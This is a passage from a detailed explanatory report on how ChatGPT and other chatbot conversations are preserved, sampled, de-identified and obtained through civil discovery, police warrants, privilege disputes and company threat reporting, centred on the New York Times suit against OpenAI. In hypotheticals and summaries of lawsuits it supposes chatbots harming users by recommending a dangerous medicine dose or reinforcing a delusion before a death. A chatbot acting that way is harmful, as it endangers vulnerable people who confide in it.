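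The allegation about searching looks more serious for OpenAI. The sets of searchable chats certainly existed, because Wang ordered the company to hand over 88 million logs in March 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. OpenAI's ability to search 78 million chats makes it harder to believe what Monaco told the court in May 2025, that the company would have had to design a search system from scratch. It does not prove that OpenAI could search 60 billion chats, since 78 million is only about 0.13% of that number.

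Intent is the hardest allegation to prove. The publishers also pointed to the number of chats deleted in December 2023, the month the Times sued. OpenAI answered that the publishers had focused on a period shortly before New Year's Day, but part of its explanation is redacted in the public version of its letter. A company that deletes chats on a schedule will always have deleted some at a time that looks suspicious. If OpenAI knowingly gave the court false information so that deletions could continue, that would be much better evidence of intent than the deletions themselves.

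The publishers want the court to find that ChatGPT's logs contained "substantial and systematic" copying of their work, tell the jury so, and bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise. They also want to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample and to recover their legal costs. They base these requests on both the disobeyed order and Rule 37(e), so they could win some of them without proving intent.

The court had not decided the motion when OpenAI responded in August. On 4 September the company filed its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which asks the district judge to rule without a trial. It is unclear whether the court has since ruled on sanctions, so the allegations remain one side's account.

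### What this means for a bereaved family

The May order may have preserved evidence for families who weren't involved in the Times lawsuit. If Anna had lived in the United States and died in June 2025 after using ChatGPT's temporary chat, OpenAI should still have had her last conversation when the lawyer wrote on day 90. If she had died that November, OpenAI would ordinarily have erased the conversation before the letter arrived. Even if she had died in June, her family would probably have needed a court's help to get the text from the restricted store.

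The publishers asked for everyone's chats because they did not know which users had obtained their articles. A family can usually identify the account, so OpenAI would have a much weaker case that a hold on it was disproportionate. In May 2025 the company offered to preserve the future conversations of any users whom the publishers could identify with evidence. Searching the archive is also less of a problem, because the family wants one person's chats and does not need to search billions of others for particular words.

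Time is the difficulty for a family like Anna's, which may not know there is a chat to preserve until it has been deleted. The Times had lawyers from the beginning and sent its preservation letter within a month of suing, but the court did not issue the order until almost 17 months after the suit.

A family's lawyer could argue that the duty began earlier if a safety flag had shown the company that a user was in danger. Under *Fujitsu*, this would depend on whether the company should have known that the chat might be relevant to a future lawsuit. The argument would be strong if an employee had read a suicide plan and then learned that the user had died, but much weaker if only software had flagged the chat. The company could say that most people who mention suicide do not die by it, and that it can't treat every flag as a sign of a future lawsuit. But if it had sent the user a crisis message,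 it might struggle to persuade a judge that it had no reason to keep the conversation for a few more weeks.

The wording of the family's first letter can also matter, because a request to preserve "the account" might lead the company to keep the saved chats and overlook deleted ones still on its servers. The letter should therefore mention deleted and temporary chats, safety flags, staff reviews, memory entries, and the model versions and system prompts in use at the time. If the person used an app built on another company's model, the family should write to both companies.

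Penalties can't replace a lost conversation. A presumption that the missing text was damaging might help a family win compensation, but the family would still not know what the chatbot had written, and neither would regulators and researchers trying to prevent another death.

Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, lawyers at Duane Morris, recommend in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that companies build systems that can pause deletion for a particular user, region or product. They present this as a way to cope with broad court orders, but it would also let a company pause deletion for one account as soon as a relative reported a death. The company would need to check who was asking, because an estranged relative could try to stop a living person from erasing private chats. A wrongful pause would delay deletion without letting the relative read the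 chats.

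## How conversations are handed over in a lawsuit

A preservation order stops a company from deleting a conversation but does not let anyone outside the company read it. In a US lawsuit, the other side gets it through discovery, the stage in which the parties must give each other relevant evidence. The publishers suing OpenAI used discovery to get 20 million ChatGPT conversations, nearly all from people not involved in the case.

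### What a party can demand

A party begins by sending a written request for documents. If the recipient objects, the lawyers must try to settle the matter themselves. If they fail, the requesting party can ask a judge to order the recipient to hand over the documents.

Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires that the material be relevant to a claim or defence and that the demand be proportionate to the needs of the case. To decide whether a demand is proportionate, the judge weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, and whether the evidence would help enough to justify the burden of producing it.

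Suppose a family sues a company whose chatbot told their son to take a dangerous dose of a medicine. His own conversations easily meet Rule 26's requirements of relevance and proportionality. Other users' conversations about the same medicine may also be relevant, because they could show that the company knew of the fault, but a judge might allow the family only a sample. The rule does not list privacy among the factors for proportionality, so judges usually treat the loss of privacy for other users as part of the burden of disclosure.

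A judge can limit the intrusion with a protective order, which restricts who may see the evidence and what they may do with it. The company labels what it hands over with terms such as "Confidential" or "Attorneys' Eyes Only", and only people who have agreed to the order's terms may read it. These orders usually forbid using the evidence outside the lawsuit, and a court can punish a lawyer who breaks one. But the other side's lawyers and experts still read the conversations, and a conversation may become public if a party relies on it in open court.

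### How the publishers and OpenAI arrived at 20 million

In May 2024 the publishers asked for chat logs related to their content. OpenAI replied that it could not readily search its compressed archive, so the two sides would have to unpack a sample. A year later the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million in June 2025. In July the publishers asked the court for 120 million conversations from between December 2022 and November 2024. They then accepted 20 million but reserved the right to ask for more.

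In August the publishers picked nearly 20 million conversations from a list that gave facts such as dates but not the text. OpenAI began retrieving and decompressing them and removing identifying details. The two sides had apparently never settled who would read the result. OpenAI says it offered a sample to be searched for relevant conversations, while the publishers say it agreed to hand over all 20 million and then broke that agreement. On 15 October they asked the court to order OpenAI to produce the whole set.

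OpenAI responded with a narrower plan. It would search for the publishers' articles using agreed search terms and n-gram matching, which finds runs of consecutive words that appear in both an article and a conversation. It would hand over the matching conversations and use automated classifiers to describe the rest, so that nobody outside the company had to read them. In its December brief, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that the publishers' own expert expected only 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations to contain their material, or 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million.

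The publishers denied that the rest were irrelevant. In a letter of 12 November, the News Plaintiffs (2025) cited OpenAI's own research. They read it as showing that 14% to 24% of users look for information on subjects the publishers also cover, such as current events, products and recipes. Their experts wanted complete conversations to study how ChatGPT uses news it retrieves from the web and how often it invents facts, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI slams court order*. The publishers also worried that negotiating search terms would reveal their legal strategy. OpenAI answered that both sides had negotiated search terms throughout the case without raising that concern.

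OpenAI's plan was well suited to finding copied sentences, but n-gram matching, which looks for shared sequences of words, would miss a reply that paraphrased an article or credited the Times with a story it never published. This problem would be worse in a lawsuit over a chatbot's effect on vulnerable users, because encouragement of a delusion has no fixed wording to search for.

### The privacy arguments

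OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) told users that the newspaper was demanding "20 million of your private ChatGPT conversations". In court, the company argued that the users had no part in the case and no chance to object. Removing names would not make a conversation about someone's finances, immigration status or trading strategy any less private.

OpenAI relied mainly on *S.E.C. v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 appeals court decision about thousands of wiretapped phone calls. The court set aside an order to hand over the recordings because the judge had not limited the order to relevant calls. It also held that a protective order was not enough to protect the people recorded. In its first objection, OpenAI (2025) also cited a 2021 case about the weight-loss app Noom, in which a judge ordered the parties to use search terms before handing over users' chats. That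 dispute concerned about 2,500 users, and OpenAI calculated that its case involved 8,000 times as many conversations.

OpenAI also accused the court of a double standard because Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its employees' logs from an internal tool built on OpenAI's models. OpenAI was right that its users' conversations were sensitive, but the Times had claimed reporters' privilege, an established legal protection for journalists' work, and the law gives ordinary chatbot users no equivalent.

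The publishers called OpenAI's privacy concern a pretext. They said that de-identification and the protective order already protected users, and that they themselves had given no cause for concern in two years of handling confidential material. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said that a company that really cared about privacy would not have collected all this data. Not collecting it would have protected users from the publishers' lawyers, but it would also have left no record of what ChatGPT wrote.

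Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that nobody had asked or even notified the users. Notifying them individually would have been awkward, because OpenAI would have had to identify the same users whose identities it was removing from the logs. A court could instead appoint a lawyer to argue for the users as a group. Without one, they depended on OpenAI to argue for them, and OpenAI had its own reasons for keeping the logs from the publishers.

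### Why the judges ordered production

In an *Order* dated 7 November 2025, Wang directed OpenAI to hand over all 20 million conversations because it had not explained why the protective order and de-identification were inadequate. Wang also cited *Concord v. Anthropic*, a California case in which a judge had ordered Anthropic to give music publishers an entire sample of 5 million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered its sample, so the California judge never had to rule on an objection based on users' privacy.

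Wang refused on 3 December to reconsider, and this time addressed relevance and proportionality. Wang found that conversations reproducing articles were relevant to the publishers' claims, and that the others were relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence because they showed what else people do with ChatGPT. Wang accepted that the privacy concerns were sincere but found the burden minimal, given the protections and the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million.

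District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed the orders on 5 January 2026. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he held Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance. Stein distinguished *Rajaratnam* because ChatGPT users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, while the phone calls in that case were recorded secretly and perhaps illegally. According to the National Law Review, he also found no legal authority requiring Wang to choose the least burdensome method.

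OpenAI had argued that Rule 26 did require this. But under the relevant part of the rule, a judge must limit discovery when a party can get the information from "some other source" that is less burdensome, and OpenAI's plan would have used the same 20 million conversations. The judges' reasoning is weaker on how much reduction is enough. Any sample looks small beside tens of billions of conversations, so the comparison does little to show whether the publishers' experts needed to read all 20 million.

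OpenAI's defence had made ordinary conversations relevant, and the sample already existed, so the ruling does not make every chatbot log available to anyone who sues. If a company admits that people mostly use its chatbot harmlessly, a judge would have less reason to order it to hand over harmless conversations.

### Nineteen billion redactions

OpenAI handed over the sample on 15 December, before Stein ruled, because Wang had refused to put the order on hold. The company had used an AI tool, with extra layers of its own, to make more than 19 billion redactions. That averages about 950 per conversation for 20 million conversations, or more than 1,200 using Wang's figure of 15.4 million logs. In a conversation of 3,000 words, 950 one-word redactions would remove almost a third of the text.

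At a hearing on 15 January 2026, Wang called the redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told OpenAI to redo them quickly and redact less (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*). OpenAI, which had described its redactions as "intentionally robust", produced a second version a week later. Software that removes every name can easily remove a newspaper's name too, and the News Plaintiffs said the second version still hid many of their names and web domains, which made it harder to search for their work.

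OpenAI also replaced the million or more missing conversations and, citing a processing error, another 731,402. Together these come to about 9% of the sample, which the publishers round up to 10%. The publishers say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had retrieved material from the web. If so, the sample could understate how often ChatGPT copied current news, even if it accurately reflected other uses.

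### The sets of 78 million and 10 million

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of conversations, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. OpenAI had assembled them for its own research on how often ChatGPT repeated training text. The conversations date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block such copying, Bloomberg Law reports. Wang told the two sides to agree on how to de-identify the sets in light of the rulings on the first sample, according to the order as quoted by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

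OpenAI had argued that these sets were incomplete and unrepresentative. That is a good reason not to use them to estimate how often ChatGPT copied articles over all its years. They are still useful for learning what ChatGPT did before the filter, and comparing them with later conversations could help show whether the filter worked. The comparison would have to account for other changes, such as new models and the addition of web search.

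In May 2026 OpenAI told the publishers that the set of 78 million conversations had been available to them since April 2025, on a computer it had provided for inspecting training data. The publishers say the company either did not know what it had handed over or hid this while arguing that disclosure would violate users' privacy. Either explanation weakens OpenAI's privacy argument, because the publishers' experts could apparently have opened the set for a year without the company objecting.

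As of 2 November 2026, the publishers were awaiting a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). No jury has yet considered what any of these conversations prove.

### How people can be recognised without their names

Software de-identifies a log by looking for details that directly identify a person, such as names, email addresses, phone numbers and account numbers, and deleting or replacing them. OpenAI says it always does this before analysing what its customers wrote. Its process is not designed to remove private details that do not directly identify anyone, such as a medical history or confidential computer code.

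A few details together can identify someone. Suppose a user writes, "I'm Maria Lopez, the only vet on the island, and I've started drinking before surgery." Software can remove the name, but anyone who works out which island it is can find the vet. Removing the mention of her job would protect her better, but it would also hide from an investigator that animals, and perhaps their owners, were at risk.

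In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. Finding people this way once took hours of work, but an AI model with web search can now do much of it. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li tested this on interviews that Anthropic had conducted with its AI interviewer and published without names. Li linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works, and in some cases could identify the interviewee.

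Scientists who describe their published research are unusually easy to find, so Li's result does not mean that a quarter of ChatGPT users could be identified. But if only one conversation in 10,000 revealed who wrote it, a sample of 20 million would still contain 2,000 such conversations. The protective order reduces the danger by keeping the ChatGPT sample private, whereas the AOL searches and Anthropic's interviews were made public. The publishers' lawyers have little reason to look for individual users and could face penalties for misusing the data. A leak would permanently remove that protection.

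### What a sample of 20 million can measure

The publishers' lower estimate was 1 conversation in 100,000. If conversations containing a harmful exchange, such as encouragement to self-harm, were equally common, a random sample of 20 million would include about 200 of them.

Another sample of the same size would probably contain a slightly different number. For rare events, the standard deviation of the count is roughly its square root, here about 14. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 28. Most samples would contain between 172 and 228 harmful conversations, or 0.86 to 1.14 per 100,000.

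| Sample size | Expected harmful conversations | 95% margin of error | Margin as a share of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million, as in *Concord v. Anthropic* | 50 | ±14 | 28% |
| 20 million | 200 | ±28 | 14% |
| 120 million | 1,200 | ±68 | 6% |
| 1.4 billion | 14,000 | ±232 | 2% |

Statisticians can also calculate the sample size needed for a given precision. Cochran's formula, which OpenAI had cited in the argument over the sample's size, is *n* = *z*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*e*², where *n* is the sample size, *p* is the expected rate, *e* is the acceptable margin of error, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a rate of 1 in 100,000 and a margin of 0.14 in 100,000, the formula gives about 20 million conversations. Reducing the margin to 0.1 in 100,000 would require about 38 million.

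A sample of 20 million is therefore large enough to estimate how common this harm is overall, but it is less useful for dating when the harm began. If 200 harmful conversations were spread evenly over the 24 months the publishers had asked about, there would be only about eight a month. A count that small could easily double or halve by chance, so an investigator might miss the effect of a faulty update that lasted a few weeks. A larger sample, or one concentrated on those weeks, would help.

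Someone also has to find the 200 harmful conversations. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless conversations, there would be about 20,000 false alarms, or 100 for every harmful conversation. Reviewers would have to read thousands of innocent people's chats to remove these errors. But the flagged conversations would be only about 0.1% of the sample, so a court could let experts open just those and a small random selection of the rest, to check what the classifier had missed.

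### What the deleted conversations do to the estimate

The margin of error accounts only for chance in drawing the sample. It is valid only if every conversation could have been chosen, but OpenAI could sample only the conversations it still had. If users delete harmful conversations more often than others, the remaining ones will understate the harm, as with the copied articles in Wang's hypothetical.

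Suppose ChatGPT users had 300,000 conversations and deleted 100,000 of them. Of the 200,000 that remain, 2 are harmful, a rate of 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that harm was five times as common among the deleted conversations, so 5 of those were harmful. Deletion has then removed 5 of the 7 harmful conversations, and the true rate, 7 in 300,000, is about 2.3 times the rate among the conversations that remain.

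If *d* is the share of conversations deleted and *k* is how many times as common harm was among them, the true rate is 1 + *d*(*k* − 1) times the surviving rate. The result depends heavily on both numbers:

| Share deleted | Harm among deleted conversations, compared with the rest | True rate, compared with the surviving rate |
|---|---|---|
| One third | Half as common | 0.83 times |
| One third | Equally common | The same |
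| 5% | Five times as common | 1.2 times |
| One third | Five times as common | 2.3 times |

The 5% in the table is roughly the share of the publishers' chosen conversations that disappeared before OpenAI produced the sample. Even if harm had been five times as common among the missing conversations, the error would be modest. Conversations that users deleted before anyone drew the sample could cause a much larger error. The publishers' motion gives the share of all conversations that OpenAI had deleted by March 2025, but the public version omits the figure, so the one-third used here is only an illustration.

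A larger sample does not correct this error. With 1.4 billion surviving conversations, the margin of error from chance would fall to 2%, but the estimate would still be less than half the true rate. An investigator would do better to examine a much smaller random sample of the deleted conversations that OpenAI still holds because of the preservation order. This could show whether deleted conversations are harmful more often than surviving ones, but the investigator would have to read conversations that people had asked the company to erase.

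### Why the sample can't explain one person's case

In the invented case of Anna, who died after confiding in a chatbot, the sample would almost certainly be useless to her family. If the 60 billion records that the publishers wanted to search were all conversations, each had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being selected. If Anna had 100 conversations, the chance that the sample included at least one of them would be about 3%, and the chance that it included two or more would be about 0.05%.

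De-identification would make a selected conversation hard for her family to recognise, and the protective order would keep them from seeing it. A single conversation might also mislead them. If the chatbot had gradually come to support a false belief over several weeks, the family would need the earlier conversations and any stored memory to understand the last one. Random sampling breaks up such a sequence because it selects conversations independently to make the estimate of frequency more reliable.

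The sample could still help the family show how common harmful conversations are. OpenAI told the court that people have hundreds of millions of ChatGPT conversations a month. At 500 million, a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 5,000 harmful conversations every month. If the company had measured that rate before Anna died, her family could argue that it knew of the danger and should have acted. They would also need Anna's own log to show that ChatGPT harmed her.

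## How police obtain conversations

Police can obtain a user's chatbot conversations without a lawsuit, either from the user's phone or from the AI company. They usually want one named person's conversations. In the United States, the main law on requests to companies is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which Congress wrote long before today's chatbots existed.

Police can often get conversations more easily from a phone than from the chatbot company. They can search the phone if its owner agrees. Otherwise, they generally need a warrant, which a judge issues on probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. Most people agree to the search, the defence lawyer Michael Price told the Washington Post in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026). The Missouri student whose messages to ChatGPT tied him to the damage to 17 cars also agreed.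 But a phone search doesn't give police any data that only the company holds.

### What each legal demand can obtain

The Act bars the companies it covers from giving the contents of users' communications to outsiders, with some exceptions. It also sets out what the government needs in order to compel disclosure.

| Demand | What police need | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A link to an investigation, usually without a judge's approval | Name, address, login times, internet addresses and means of payment |
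| Court order under section 2703(d) | Specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation | Other non-content records about the account |
| Search warrant | Probable cause, which a judge must accept | Prompts, replies and uploaded files |

The text of the Act still lets police obtain some content more than 180 days old without a warrant. A federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that this was unconstitutional for email, and technology companies have generally insisted on a warrant for content since then.

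A safety flag doesn't clearly belong to any one category in the table. The Act defines contents as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, and a flag marked "violence" indicates something about what the user wrote, so police would be wise to get a warrant for it.

OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (OpenAI, 2026), in force since 1 January 2026, makes the same distinction. US authorities need at least a subpoena for non-content data and a warrant or its equivalent for content. They must identify the account unambiguously and specify a time period. OpenAI tells the user before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids it or circumstances are exceptional, such as a risk that notice would endanger someone.

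Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland contract with OpenAI's Irish company, which requires an order authorised by an Irish judge. Police in France or Germany must normally go through their own government to get this order, though OpenAI may sometimes accept a foreign order directly.

Section 2703(f) of the Act lets police, but not bereaved families, require a company to preserve an account's existing data before getting a warrant. Police send a written request, which needs no judge's approval, and the company must keep the data for 90 days, renewable for another 90. If a suspect deletes a chat on day 0 and police send a request on day 20, the company must keep any copy it still has until day 110, or day 200 with a renewal.

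The Act lets a company disclose data without a legal order if it believes in good faith that an emergency puts someone in danger of death or serious injury. The company may refuse. OpenAI asks the officer to explain why there is no time to get a legal order and how the data would avert the danger. Once a user has died and nobody else is at risk, this exception no longer applies, and police need a warrant to read the chats.

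### Whether the Act covers chatbots

The Act applies to services that let people send and receive electronic communications, and to services that store or process data for the public. According to Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, a panel of privacy lawyers in 2026 thought many chatbots probably count as both, but accepted that a court could disagree because the Act's definitions are outdated.

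A chatbot prompt may legally count as a communication even though it is sent to a machine. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, points out that for more than 20 years courts have treated the data passing between a browser and a website as electronic communications, though no person is at the other end. Courts have also treated search queries as the contents of communications, and a chatbot prompt is hard to distinguish from a search query or from other data sent to a website.

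The Act's rules for storage and processing services protect content only if a company holds it solely to store or process it for the customer and is not authorised to use it for anything else. A company that trains models on chats, or uses them to sell advertising, arguably does not meet those conditions. A user who agrees to training might then lose some legal protection without knowing it.

Federal agents have so far acted as though the Act applies. In 2025 a Department of Homeland Security agent cited it when seeking a warrant for ChatGPT data. Pfefferkorn treats this as a concession that the government needs a warrant, but she admits that the agent may have copied the wording from a warrant template for email data.

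If the Act did not apply, its ban on voluntarily disclosing users' chats would not apply either, and users would depend on the Constitution and each company's policy. OpenAI promises in its policy to require a warrant. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has a vaguer policy that refers to "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant". Even if the Act applies, it does not bar the use at trial of evidence that police obtained by violating it. A defendant who wants such evidence excluded has to rely on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches.

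### The Fourth Amendment and searches for an unknown user

In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that a bank customer had no constitutional right to privacy in the bank's records of his account, because he had shared that information with the bank. If courts applied that rule to chatbots, the Fourth Amendment would protect almost none of what people type into them.

The court has since narrowed the rule. In 2018 it protected months of phone location records. On 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it also protected the location history that Google stores for users who switch the feature on. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a 6–3 majority that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do".

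*Chatrie* helps chatbot users but does not settle their case, because a phone records its location automatically, while a user chooses to type each message. An article from Best Lawyers argues that *Warshak* is the closer precedent, since people also choose to write emails and entrust them to a company. *Warshak* is the better comparison, but it binds federal courts in only four states. As of May 2026, no federal court appeared to have decided whether the Fourth Amendment protects chat histories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026).

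The same report describes the 2025 Homeland Security warrant, which sought to identify a ChatGPT user from a conversation. Investigators knew a suspect in a child exploitation case only by an online username. The suspect had told an undercover agent about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, and had shared the reply. The warrant ordered OpenAI to identify the account that had produced this exchange on about 18 April 2025. The conversation was unrelated to the crime, so it could only help prove the suspect's identity.

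That warrant sought one person, and the exchange was so odd that it was unlikely to match anyone else. A warrant for everyone who asked how to buy a particular poison could expose many people with innocent reasons. *Chatrie* leaves open whether such searches are valid. Police in that case had asked Google which phones were near a robbed credit union, and the justices sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) explains.

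Pfefferkorn wants AI companies to refuse broad requests from the start. After Google began answering warrants for data on which phones were near a crime scene, such warrants grew to more than a quarter of all US warrants it received. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. An AI company could also make itself unable to comply by encrypting chats with keys that only users hold.

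### How often police ask

OpenAI publishes half-yearly counts of the government requests it receives. The table combines its reports for late 2024 and late 2025 with the newest totals from its *Trust & transparency* page, which does not give the number of requests OpenAI answered.

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 (43 answered) | 13 (10 answered) | 1 (1 answered) |
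| July–December 2025 | 224 (146 answered) | 75 (62 answered) | 10 (1 answered) |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83% of content requests and 65% of non-content requests. It does not explain why it disclosed nothing for the others. Some agencies may have named accounts that did not exist, or sent a subpoena where OpenAI required a warrant. OpenAI also disclosed data in response to one of ten emergency requests. This might reflect strict standards or poor requests, but the figures are not detailed enough to determine which.

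Content requests nearly doubled in the following six months, and non-content requests almost tripled. The numbers are still small for a service that more than a tenth of the world's population uses every week. OpenAI handed over content from 84 accounts in the second half of 2025.

Anthropic received only two content requests in the same half-year and answered both. It also received 20 non-content requests, of which it answered seven, and no emergency requests. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic also counts requests to preserve data. It received seven, covering 29 accounts, so police asked it to preserve data more often than they asked for conversations.

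These totals understate how much reaches the police. They exclude phone searches and US national security demands, which OpenAI may report only as a range (here, 0 to 249). They also exclude reports that companies make without a government request. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material, and in the first half of 2026 OpenAI sent 126,597 such reports to the US clearing house, about 160 times the number of government requests it received.

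### Whether conversations are privileged

Some communications are off limits to prosecutors even when police have a valid warrant. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer to get or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit or trial.

When FBI agents arrested Benjamin Heppner in November 2025, they searched his home under a warrant and seized about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude. Heppner, a financial executive, was accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was under investigation, he had used Claude to work out possible defences and then shared the results with his lawyers.

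In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read the chats a defendant named Heppner had with Claude. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Defendant's Own AI Legal Research Isn't Protected by Attorney-Client Privilege* (2026) reproduces much of the opinion. Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, and that the chats were not confidential because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company train on them and disclose them to authorities. He thought it was less clear whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice, but decided against him because his lawyers had not told him to use Claude. He rejected the work-product claim for the same reason.

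The point about confidentiality is the weakest. Email companies also store messages and give them to the authorities when the law requires it, yet a client can email a lawyer without losing the privilege. Rakoff's argument about training may not apply to users who have opted out of it.

Roth and Wexler (2026), in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, dispute the claim that privilege covers only conversations with a lawyer. Courts already protect some exchanges with accountants and interpreters whose help a client needs to get legal advice, even if the client brought them in. Roth and Wexler want courts to apply the same necessity test to chatbots. Someone who used Claude to organize a confused story before meeting a lawyer might pass. But some courts require the outsider's help to be "nearly indispensable", and many chats would not meet that standard.

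Other courts have been more protective. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan shielded the ChatGPT queries of a woman who was suing her employer without a lawyer. According to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*, the court reasoned that AI platforms are "tools, not persons", so using one did not amount to showing her work to the other side. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* reports that in June 2026 another judge blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for the ChatGPT records of John Recchio, a defendant in a business dispute. His opponents planned to appeal.

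Privilege has also been disputed before investigators obtained the chats. Prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI for the ChatGPT records of Richard Kim, a former chief executive facing fraud charges. His lawyers objected that the records would reveal what he had discussed with them. On 15 June the judge told OpenAI not to respond until she had ruled, according to *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege* (Lee, 2026). It is unclear how she ruled.

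None of these rulings would protect a user who confided in a chatbot about drugs, an affair or thoughts of suicide, but the "AI privilege" that Sam Altman proposed in June 2025 might. The best argument for it is that many people are too ashamed to see a professional or can't afford one, and they will be less candid with a chatbot if prosecutors can read the conversation.

Robbins rejects that argument in *Against an AI Privilege* because lawyers and therapists owe duties to their clients and can lose their licences for breaking them, while a chatbot owes none. Robbins also warns that a privilege would hide evidence about AI companies when courts need it. Peter Swire, a law professor, made a related point in Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*: "Companies always prefer to have rules that shield them from liability".

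How much a privilege would protect companies depends on who could waive it. A client can waive attorney-client privilege without the lawyer's consent. If an AI privilege worked the same way, an injured user could still use the log against the company, but someone attacked by a user could not, because the privilege would belong to the attacker. Treating chatbots like therapists would also raise the question of whether companies must warn people whom users threaten, since many US states require therapists to act when a patient seriously threatens to hurt someone.

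### When companies go to the police themselves

No general federal law requires an AI company to report a threat of violence, but the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act allows the company to do so. OpenAI said in April 2026 that it tells the police if a human reviewing a flagged chat finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

One such report led to a conviction in Florida. OpenAI told the FBI that a ChatGPT user had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). Local police identified the woman and found that the user, Darren Zhou, had been sending her anonymous messages. Police said the chats made the threats more credible. Zhou pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years' probation. He would have had difficulty challenging OpenAI's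 scan of his chats under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts the government but not companies acting on their own initiative.

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account, and the company banned it. Staff considered telling the police but decided that the activity did not meet OpenAI's threshold for doing so, according to 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself.

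OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting. It discovered only later, once police had named Van Rootselaar, that she had used a second account to get around the ban, CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports. It gave police that account too.

The company therefore held at least four kinds of record: the flag, the staff's decision not to refer her, data from the banned account and data from the second one. The RCMP had her devices, but they would not have shown what OpenAI's reviewers knew in June 2025. OpenAI's public statements do not make clear how much of the flagged text the company still had when the attack happened eight months later. CP24 (2026) could describe the flagged activity only as unspecified uses of the chatbot that raised alarm about possible violence. Without the messages and the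 reviewers' notes, outsiders cannot judge whether staff misapplied the threshold or the threshold itself was wrong.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, said the company would refer the June 2025 account to police if it discovered the account today, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. But the wording OpenAI published in April still requires a risk to be imminent, so a reviewer who applied it strictly could again decide not to report someone who attacks more than seven months later.

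A lower threshold for reporting users to police would catch more planned attacks, but it would also send police to the homes of more novelists, angry teenagers and people in a mental health crisis. OpenAI has refused to disclose how many users it has reported, so nobody outside the company can tell how often its reports have led police to a real danger or to someone who posed no threat.

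## Who can obtain the conversations of a user who has died

When a user dies by suicide, or kills someone and then themselves, police may have nobody to prosecute and little reason to seek a warrant for the chats. Relatives who want to know what happened then have to get the chats another way. In the United States, their access depends mainly on whether they represent the user's estate, and in the United Kingdom, on whether the user was a child.

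### The killing of Suzanne Adams

In early August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, beat and strangled his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in the house they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut, and then killed himself. Adams had never used ChatGPT, but according to the lawsuits that followed, her son had talked to it for hundreds of hours.

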